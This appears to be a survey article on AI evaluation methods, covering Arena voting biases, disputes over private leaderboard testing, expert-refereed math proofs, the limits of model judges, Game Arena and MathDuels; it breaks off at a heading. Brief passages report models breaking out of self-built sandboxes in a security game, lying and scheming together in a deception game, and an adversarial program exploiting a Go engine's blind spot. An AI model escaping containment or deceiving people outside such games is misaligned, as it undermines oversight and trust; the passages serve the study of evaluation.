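Voters like long answers, and answers with headings, bold type and lists, even when the content is no better. In August 2024 the organisers introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the formula:

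P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B + style advantage of A) / 400))

The style advantage is a weighted sum of the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The software estimates the weights and the ratings together from all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its total advantage is about 70 points. If the software estimates that A's extra length is worth 50 of those points, A's rating is only 20 points above B's. Length mattered far more than formatting.

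The organisers have since found other biases and, as before, added a term to the formula for each. In March 2026 they began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

Corrections like this can go wrong when the feature they adjust for is also a sign of quality. A long answer may be padded, or it may include a step that the short one left out. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on model judges. The correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. But on a dataset where better answers tended to be longer, the share of the two best answers that the method recovered fell from 58% to 52%. Voters' prompts include both kinds,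 so a single weight for length will correct too much in some cases and too little in others.

### Llama 4 and The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place in the Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download, had earned that place. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The organisers said Meta had not done what they expected of developers, and they changed their policies. The public version ranked 32nd when they tested it and 260th in November 2026.

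Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the Arena in a single month before the release. They studied two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few large developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best score.

A developer can gain from luck alone by testing many versions of a model and picking the one that scores highest. A new model with about 4,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions to that precision, the highest score would be expected to be about 10 points too high. New votes after the model's release remove this luck, but if the versions really differ, the developer keeps the advantage of having picked the one that best suits the voters' taste.

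Large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. This is good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it is less clear how many places a developer would gain in the live ranking.

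The organisers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although they listed only 47 as retired. Of the models they retired without notice, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. A retired model keeps a rating based on old votes, prompts and opponents, while its rivals' ratings keep changing.

Several of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than competing models. The organisers replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, so those who submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use. They also disputed the study's figure for the share of votes that went to open models, which they put at about 40%. This disagreement is mostly about which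 models count as open, because Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't resolve the main statistical complaint, because picking the best of many versions raises a score even if every developer is allowed to do it.

### Whether voters can still tell strong models apart

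Two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking on 8 April 2026, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the Arena's weekly results, gives the scores from seven months later. The last column shows the results of applying the Elo formula to those scores.

| Model | Rank | Rating | Votes | Expected score against Claude Opus 4.6 |
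|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | 53.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 50.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 49.7% |

Chatbot Arena voters hardly distinguish Opus 5.5 from Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Opus 5.5 leads by three points in the Arena, well within the margin of error, but by about 150 Elo points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. GPT-6 Astra, which solved all but one of the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, was not in the Arena's top 15. In another of the site's text rankings it was 15th, 22 points behind the leader, so voters would be expected to prefer its answer to the leader's 47% of the time.

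More votes can confirm a small gap between two models, but the gap stays small. About 50 head-to-head votes are enough to establish that one model is 100 points better than another. A gap of seven points takes about 10,000 votes, and a gap of three takes more than 50,000. The Arena can collect that many, so in principle it could always rank its models. But the ranking wouldn't show whether a model that wins 51% of votes is slightly better on most prompts or much better on a few.

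The second possibility could hide a lot of progress. Suppose an expert would prefer model A's answer to model B's 90% of the time, a gap of 382 points, but voters notice the difference on only one prompt in ten, perhaps because most prompts are easy and both answers are fine. If voters choose at random on the other nine, A wins 54% of the votes and the gap shrinks to 28 points, close to the 26 points between first and tenth place in the November ranking.

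Results for web design support this explanation. The Arena runs a separate ranking in which voters compare working web pages. First and tenth place in that ranking were 81 points apart, enough for the leader to beat the tenth-place model about 61% of the time. The leader was Claude Fable 5.2, which placed seventh in the text ranking. A voter can click on a page and see that a button does nothing, whereas few voters will check the facts in a long answer. Another possible explanation is that chat has improved less than coding, and the two explanations are hard to separate using votes alone.

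*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. That may be true of the top ten, but voters do distinguish between models that are further apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 1451, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in autumn 2025. By November 2026 it was 95th, and models from 2023 held the last places.

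In June 2026 the organisers added Agent Arena, a ranking that relies less on votes. It records what users do while a model works for them, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. At first, the organisers scored how well a model took direction by checking whether it fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, and the newest models needed fewer corrections, so in September the organisers changed the measure to count every turn they could judge.

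### First Proof: mathematicians as referees

Experts should notice differences that the public misses. First Proof, founded by a group of mathematicians, has experts referee AI solutions to problems from current research. The contributors have already solved each problem, so the organisers know that a proof exists and roughly how long it is. The solutions are unpublished, so a model can't find them online.

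In the June 2026 round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several systems on ten problems. Referees didn't know which system had written a solution. They used the grades of an academic journal: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, and rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

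In the next round, in October, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours each to solve ten new problems without human help. All the problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists the results:

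- ProofCouncil passed nine problems. It is a harness, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work, and it uses GPT-6 Astra.
- GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven.
- MerLean, another harness, passed four.
- Siege, a harness from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5, passed three.
- Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none.

The new negative scores were meant to stop systems from wasting referees' time with bad proofs. If a wrong proof scores −1, a right one 1 and no answer 0, a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined five of the problems, so it passed three of the five it attempted. Humanize submitted proofs with major errors on every problem.

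Correctness scores are already close to the maximum. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and each was solved by at least one system. Referees were harder to satisfy on the other two criteria, citations and exposition. They judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, so some of its correct proofs must have been badly written.

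These criteria will probably separate good systems for longer than correctness will, because a proof that is already correct can usually still be made clearer. But models have also improved at citation. In June, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the lack of citations was "egregious". In October, the organisers found that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before.

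Ten problems are too few to rank systems of similar ability. A system that solves 80% of such problems on average would pass nine or more in 38% of rounds, and seven or fewer in 32%. So the gap between ProofCouncil and Astra could be due to chance, even though a harness that checks Astra's work ought to do better than Astra alone. Comparisons between rounds are also unreliable. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each passed two more problems in October than in June, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

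First Proof's organisers can replace problems that have become too easy, which isn't possible with a fixed exam. Their main constraint is the time it takes to read proofs. The systems submitted 45 solutions in October, and each needed two or three referees, so 90 to 135 reports were required. Astra's ten solutions cost a total of $36 to produce. If the organisers chose problems with longer proofs to keep the test hard, each report would take longer to write.

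AI proofs are also unusually hard to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models cite published results but overstate them. Their proofs may also have a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. Nikhil Srivastava, another organiser, told Harvard FAS that some of the June solutions had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail in the hardest parts. Referees have to check everything in a proof that reads smoothly throughout, because it lacks the visible mistakes that tend to show where a student got lost.

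### GDPval: professionals as opponents and judges

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses experts to judge office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

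At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March. If we treat those percentages as expected scores, the whole rise is worth about 290 Elo points in six months. (They count a tie as a full win, so this is only a rough figure.)

GDPval therefore has a maximum score, even though its judges only decide which piece of work is better. The work that models are compared against never improves, so the test's difficulty is fixed. Once a model wins or ties every comparison, the test can't show whether the next model is better.

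Artificial Analysis removed this limit in its version, GDPval-AA, which compares the work of different models and turns the results into Elo ratings. At launch, it also replaced the professional judges with a model. The ratings can keep rising, but they don't show how models compare with professionals, which GDPval was designed to measure. A model could lead its rivals by 100 points even if all of them were worse than professionals.

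Evaluators could keep the connection by entering the professionals' work as one more competitor. But that work's rating would become less precise as models pulled ahead, because a competitor's results show little about how far behind it is when it almost always loses. Artificial Analysis now lists GDPval-AA outside its main index. The pairwise test in the index, AA-Briefcase, compares models' task success, analysis and presentation on 91 tasks.

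Expert judging is also hard to continue from one year to the next. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts judge models' answers to executives' decisions, points out that a new group of evaluators would give different scores. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study. A test meant to track models for years would have to keep the same experts or check how much each new group differs from the last.

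### Models as judges

A model can grade thousands of answers in an hour, at any time and for little money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early proposal to use models as judges, describes two main methods. The judge can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, since ten models form 45 pairs and the Arena's 427 would form more than 90,000. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments but is less stable, because the scores may all shift when the judge model changes.

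The best judge in that early work agreed with human experts about 85% of the time. Its successors are better, but model judges have many known biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which judges preferred their own answers, longer answers and answers with lists, and in which the order of the options affected their choice. Judges can also be inconsistent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked the same questions again.

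High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, in which a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five of the 20 the judge gets wrong, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20, so its true score is 95. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so the judge gives it 95. B shares only five and gets 85, so the better model receives the lower score.

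The effect also appears with real models, though they don't overlap so neatly. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models from July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama was 79% accurate on the test, and the ranking differed considerably from the one based on the correct answers. If all we know is that a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, we can be sure which of two models is better only if their true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points. To separate models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with experts more than 99% of the time.

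### How many expert labels a judge can save

The natural remedy is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Experts grade a small random sample of answers, and the judge grades the same sample and a much larger set. The corrected score is:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

If the judge is too generous by five points, the part in brackets will be about −5 and cancel the error. The corrected score is right on average, however bad the judge is. A bad judge does make the score noisy, because measuring the bias well then takes a large sample.

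Dorner and colleagues calculate how many expert labels this method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means the judge's verdicts carry no information. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone. They prove that no unbiased method does better if experts grade a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts.

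The main theorem is about a judge that is no better than the model it grades. If the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers, then ρ² is at most one half. In that case, adding the judge's labels can at most double the effective number of expert labels. A thousand expert labels and any number of the judge's labels are at best as good as two thousand expert labels.

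An example shows why a fairly accurate judge can be of so little use. A strong model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good, and the judge agrees with experts on 85% of them:

| Experts' verdict | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good answers | 810 | 90 |
| 100 bad answers | 60 | 40 |

The judge gives the model 87%, close to its true score of 90%. But it misses 60 of the 100 bad answers, and 90 of the 130 it rejects are good. That is 150 mistakes by the judge, more than the 100 model mistakes that evaluators want to count. Here ρ² is only about 0.07, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 108 expert labels alone.

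Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels a model judge saves in practice. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a label used with a judge was usually worth less than two labels alone. The clear exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat, but the value stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

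### Grading the strongest model

The theorem matters most for the best available model, because no better model exists to judge it. To measure a true success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points, evaluators need roughly 900 expert-graded answers. A judge no better than the model could reduce that to 450 at best. That is a useful saving, but 450 is still ten times the number of solutions that First Proof's 30 reviewers graded in two days.

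The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is often false. A judge that makes half as many mistakes in grading as the model makes in answering can make each expert label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can make it worth up to 20. Evaluators can therefore get more from model judges by making the judge's job easier. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a new harness that its developers tried on First Proof's October problems, using a model to compare the results with the published answers. Comparing results is much easier than refereeing proofs, but the judge could pass a correct result with a faulty argument, and the developers say that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

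Judging is also easier when experts write a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, and a model checks each item. Artificial Analysis grades GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, this way. But a rubric gives an open-ended test a maximum score, as a fixed exam has. Once a model's answers meet every item, better answers can't raise its score.

A judge can also check an answer before reaching a verdict, for example by running code or looking up a source. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that use explicit checks like these. Rival models can also help by pointing out each other's errors, as in SepaRank. These methods could make a judge more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the limit of two would no longer apply. Evaluators would still need expert labels to find out whether the judge was more accurate.

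Dorner and colleagues note that their result covers any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowd workers, so it can also apply to the Arena's voters. The votes are the ground truth for which answers people prefer, so they have no bias to correct when used to measure that. But if they are used to measure which answers are better, and voters are right less often than the models they compare, nine million votes can at most double the value of the expert judgements evaluators have.

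## Kaggle Game Arena: models playing against each other

The rules of chess decide who has won, so a match between two models needs no answer key, expert or vote. The opponent supplies the difficulty. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Kaggle Game Arena on this principle in August 2025. The launch announcement, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, argues that games get harder as the opponent gets more intelligent. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the site an "evergreen benchmark" in a post quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*

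A single-player game is a fixed test because it doesn't get harder as models improve. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models went from barely winning this single-player card game to winning at least 90% of the time at the easiest setting within months. They won up to 20% of the time at the hardest setting, so that setting can still measure improvement.

Models in Game Arena play against each other, so the opponents improve as fast as the field does. The test stays about equally hard for each new generation and gets harder only for older models that stay in the pool.

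### Three games

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe the set-up for chess, poker and Werewolf. The models play through text alone, without tools.

In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. On every turn, a model receives the position and the moves so far and must write a legal move without being given a list of them. A model that writes an illegal move gets three more tries and loses the game if they all fail. The researchers fit Elo-style ratings to all the results and set the weakest model's rating to zero.

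Poker involves far more luck. Two models play no-limit Texas hold'em, and each starts every hand with 100 big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. To reduce the luck, the software deals each sequence of 100 hands twice, and the models swap seats and cards the second time. If one model wins 60 chips with a pair of aces and its opponent wins 40 with the same aces, the first model comes out 20 ahead. Some luck remains, because the two plays of a hand diverge as soon as the models bet differently.

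Each pair plays 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 with ten models. The score is the average number of big blinds a model wins per 100 hands. Models can read the earlier hands in a sequence, including the cards their opponent held, so they can try to adapt to the opponent's habits.

Werewolf has eight players and is mostly conversation. Two players are secretly werewolves, who choose someone to eliminate each night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. During the day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when there are as many werewolves as villagers left.

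The researchers had to rebalance this game before using it. In 500 trial games with Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight roles, the village won 73% of the time. The seer could reveal itself at once and the doctor could protect it every night, which the werewolves could do little to counter. The researchers barred the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made other changes, which together lowered the village's win rate to 57%.

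A player's win rate in Werewolf depends on its role and teammates as well as its skill. The official rating therefore compares how often models win in the same role, and gives more weight to the roles that best distinguish the models. The rating is based on 31,472 games between eight models.

### The results of early 2026

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf rating |
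|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | ‑15.2 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.4% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

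A dash means that the model did not play. In chess, Gemini 3 Pro is 392 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which corresponds to an expected score of about 90%. It is 1,089 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to an expected score of 99.8%. The order is very different in poker, where GPT-5.2 comes first and Gemini 3 Pro loses 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

Chess separates these models far better than votes on chat answers do. The first- and tenth-place models are about 1,200 points apart, compared with 26 in Chatbot Arena's November ranking. Chess does not clearly separate the top two, because Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by only 28 points and the margins of error are about 100 points either way.

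When the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to assess the positions, most models were about level in the opening and separated in the middle of the game, so memorised openings don't explain the gaps between them. Weaker models also made more illegal moves as games went on. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries a game, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. A low chess rating therefore partly reflects trouble keeping track of the board, a more basic failing than poor strategy.

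Google's models lead two of the three games on Google's platform, and Google's researchers used one of these models to balance the rules of Werewolf. This is a reason for caution, although the code is public and Gemini 3 Pro's losses at poker are evidence against general favouritism.

The chess ranking continued to separate newer models. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken the lead with 1415 points, about 101 more than Gemini 3 Pro (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). That gap gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an expected score of 64% against Gemini 3 Pro.

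### Players who beat each other in a circle

GPT-5 mini lost more at poker than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. This is unlikely to be luck. The two models played 20,000 hands in 100 mirrored sequences, and even if each sequence counts as only one match, 65% is about three standard errors above 50%.

The two models' styles may explain it. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first. Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises, more than any other model, so GPT-5 mini could have won many small pots without a good hand. The same habit would have lost it a lot of chips against opponents that re-raised often. Grok 4, which re-raised more than half the time, won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

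This upset becomes a circle if Gemini 3 Pro beats any of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. A single rating for each model can't represent a circle. If A beats B in 70% of their matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, then each wins half its matches overall. The Elo formula therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. All three predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points, and more matches won't improve them.

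The ranking also depends on which other models enter. With one A, one B and eight copies of C in the pool, B wins 66% of its matches on average and A wins 34%. B finishes first, although A beats it 70% of the time. A developer that enters several similar models can therefore change the order of its rivals without improving any of its own.

Some circles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, appear only by chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none in the full Werewolf results, where every model had a winning record against all those ranked below it. When they drew random samples of 1,000 games, they found about two circles per sample. Evaluators therefore need many games to tell a real circle from an accidental one.

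Even without circles, the choice of measure matters. Grok 4 came third at poker by chips because it won heavily against weak opponents, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. The better measure depends on whether the reader wants to know which model will win the most money (chips) or which usually wins (matches).

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) fits one ranking to ten games and balances them so that a game with many matches can't dominate. It also runs fewer matches between pairs of models whose order is already clear, which saved about 62% of matches. But the overall winner still depends on which games the organisers include. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.2 at two of the three games above, and adding a second kind of poker might tie them at two each.

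### Measuring the whole field

Like other relative scores, these results can't show whether the whole field has improved. The ten poker scores add up to zero however well the models play, so the nine models other than GPT-5 mini average +10.5 only because GPT-5 mini lost so much.

A fixed opponent provides a reference point that comparing the ten models with each other cannot. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands: half a big blind per hand in one seat and a whole one in the other. GPT-5 mini lost about 95, so it would have done better to fold every hand.

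For chess, the researchers play models against Stockfish at several strength settings and use the engine's known ratings to place the models on an external scale. They include weaker settings because full-strength Stockfish would beat every frontier model, as Google acknowledges, and those games wouldn't show which models are stronger. The ratings are less reliable for models that are weaker or stronger than every setting used.

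Without such a link, ratings from different pools can't be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1415 points in Game Arena and 1874 on another chess list in the same month, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The difference comes from the opponents and the zero point, not from how well the model plays.

Old models can serve as fixed opponents too. OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's chess exhibition in August 2025, as Chessdom reported. In the ratings of early 2026, it was 316 points behind the new leader, Gemini 3 Pro, so its expected score against that model was about 14%. Since o3 had not changed, this is good evidence that the best models had improved at chess. The method stops working when developers withdraw their old models.

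### When a game runs out

Better opponents make a game harder only until they play it perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) lists checkers and Connect Four among the games that researchers have solved, meaning they know how to get the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. With perfect play, checkers is a draw and the first player wins at Connect Four. Bowling and colleagues essentially solved a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The no-limit version in Game Arena allows many more bets and remains unsolved, though specialised programs already beat the best professionals at it.

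A solved game can still be a useful test if models play it badly. Game Arena ranks models at Four in a Row (Connect Four). According to an earlier issue of the same digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered that ranking in March 2026 with a rating 199 points above the previous leader's. That gap puts its expected score against the previous leader at about 76%. But once two models play perfectly, whichever goes first will win. If they take turns going first, they will split the points, and the ranking will never separate them.

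Chess is unsolved, but the top engines already draw most of their games from the normal starting position. If the stronger of two engines wins 2% of its games and draws the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of only seven Elo points. Engine tournament organisers therefore choose openings that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. The better engine can then win from the favoured side and draw from the other.

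Game Arena also has a version of chess with imposed openings, but its purpose is to test a wider range of positions. The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence when they could choose, so the researchers started games from 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed. If language models ever draw as often as engines do, the organisers could choose unbalanced openings instead.

Designers could also add games. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special power. Patel reports that models carried out brilliant secret schemes together but were still limited in long-term strategy. A richer game postpones the problem, but people have to find, balance and maintain it, so the difficulty then comes from the designers as well as the opponents.

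### Beating a champion without playing well

A model that ranks first in a pool has shown only that it can beat the others in it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and became better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and that program won more than 97% of its games.

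The attacking program led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three results form a circle. A rating based only on its games against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above a superhuman player.

The same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack remained vulnerable.

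Ordinary play had not exposed this flaw because neither KataGo nor its usual opponents looked for it. Language models that learned from similar data could also share weaknesses, and a tournament among them might never reveal them. To test robustness, evaluators need opponents trained to find a particular model's mistakes, though those opponents may otherwise play poorly.

### From games to useful work

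In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) argues that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation that AI assistants will need at work. That is plausible, but a model can also earn a high rating in a game by being good at only that game.

Queen, a small language model from Princeton, has a chess rating of 2697, about the level of a strong grandmaster. It contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that reads the board. When the researchers removed that network, the rating fell to 514 and the model lost all 32 games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was among the best models at programming when it came eighth of eleven at chess.

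He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far skill carries over. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained a small model on three social games and tested it against a much stronger one. Its win rate rose from 33% to 81% on those games, and from 39% to 54% on three games it had not trained on. Some of the skill was general, but the gain on new games was less than a third as large. A developer that trained heavily on Game Arena's public games could probably raise its models' ratings much more than their usefulness. Keeping some games secret would make this harder.

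Another remedy is to make the contest resemble useful work. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) ran over 7,000 matches between 13 models at seven games. Some were traditional, such as chess and poker. Others involved debating, getting an opponent to reveal a secret phrase, or setting problems in mathematics and computer security.

In the mathematics game, the software picks a whole number up to 1,000, and one model has to write a question whose answer is that number. The same model then has to solve its own question with the number hidden. If it succeeds, the opponent gets the question. Random or impossible questions are unlikely to pass this check, though a model that misreads its own question the same way twice could still pass.

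Models from early 2025 were poor at setting questions. Fewer than 10% of games ended with the opponent answering a valid question wrongly. In the security game, each model had to build a restricted programming environment and then break out of it to prove that escape was possible. Fewer than 2% of these attempts succeeded. A contest can therefore be too hard at first to separate models, as a fixed exam can, even when the models write the questions.

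*CodeClash* (2025) describes a contest closer to a programmer's job. In each of several rounds, the models edit their programs, and the programs then compete. Nobody tells a model which bug to fix or feature to add, so it has to work out from earlier results what would help it win. Across 1,680 tournaments, models' solutions became less alike with each round, even against the same opponent.

The tournaments also included a program written by a human expert as an outside reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models, did not win a single round against it. That result dates from November 2025, and newer models may well do better, but it showed how far the model was behind expert-written code, which its wins over other models could not show. If the program stays in the contest unchanged, each new generation of models can play it, and the results will show whether models have improved.

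## MathDuels: models writing problems for each other

In 1535 the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia accepted a challenge from a rival, Antonio Maria Fior. Each man left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia soon solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none. The result showed that Tartaglia had found a general solution to cubic equations before any method was publicly known (Henniger and Poesia, *The Token Games*, 2026).

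MathDuels applies this idea to language models by having them write math problems for each other. These problems can draw on all of mathematics, whereas a chess player can only challenge its opponent within the rules of chess. If models improve at writing problems as fast as they improve at solving them, the test should stay hard without human effort.

That would be useful, because people are finding it harder to write problems that models can't solve. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, mostly at a three-day workshop. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) reports that 41 were still unsolved after five models had tried once each. Twenty runs each by three of those models reduced the number unsolved to 16, and three runs by two models that think for longer reduced it to two. A question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so no single model necessarily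 solved that many.

### How a duel works

Xu and colleagues had 19 models write 30 problems each, five in each of six fields such as algebra and probability. Some entrants are the same model at high and low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. A model writes each problem in three stages:

1. It writes itself a prompt for creating a hard problem in the given field.
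2. It follows that prompt to write a problem and an answer, which must be a single mathematical expression.
3. It rewrites the problem, once or several times, so that solving it takes deeper reasoning.

Every other model then tries to solve the problem, and software compares each answer with the author's. If any answer differs, a verifier model (GPT-5.4 at high effort) checks whether the problem has exactly one well-defined answer. The verifier discards the problem if it doesn't. Otherwise, it picks the correct answer from those the models gave, and it can overrule the author.

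For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a sound problem that it couldn't solve. The task was to count the sets of numbers from 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This amounts to choosing hours on a clock face that are all at least three hours apart. Kimi answered 199, while most of the other models found the correct answer, 98.

Xu and colleagues then fit the Rasch model to all the results, which puts solvers' abilities and problems' difficulties on one scale. The Rasch model alone would give an infinitely low difficulty to any problem that every solver gets right, so they add a mild penalty for extreme difficulties. The size of this penalty affects how easy such a problem appears.

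An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. This could reward mistakes, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues exclude discarded problems from the ratings. If a problem is sound but its author's answer is wrong, they cap its difficulty at the average for the problems that author answered correctly.

Suppose an author writes 30 problems. It correctly answers 20 of them, which have an average difficulty of 1400, and gets the other 10 wrong, which have an average difficulty of 2000. Without the cap, its rating would be 1600. If all 10 problems it got wrong are above 1400, the cap lowers its rating to 1400, the same as if it had never written those 10. The safeguards therefore remove the reward for wrong answers but don't penalise them.

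### Good solvers and good authors

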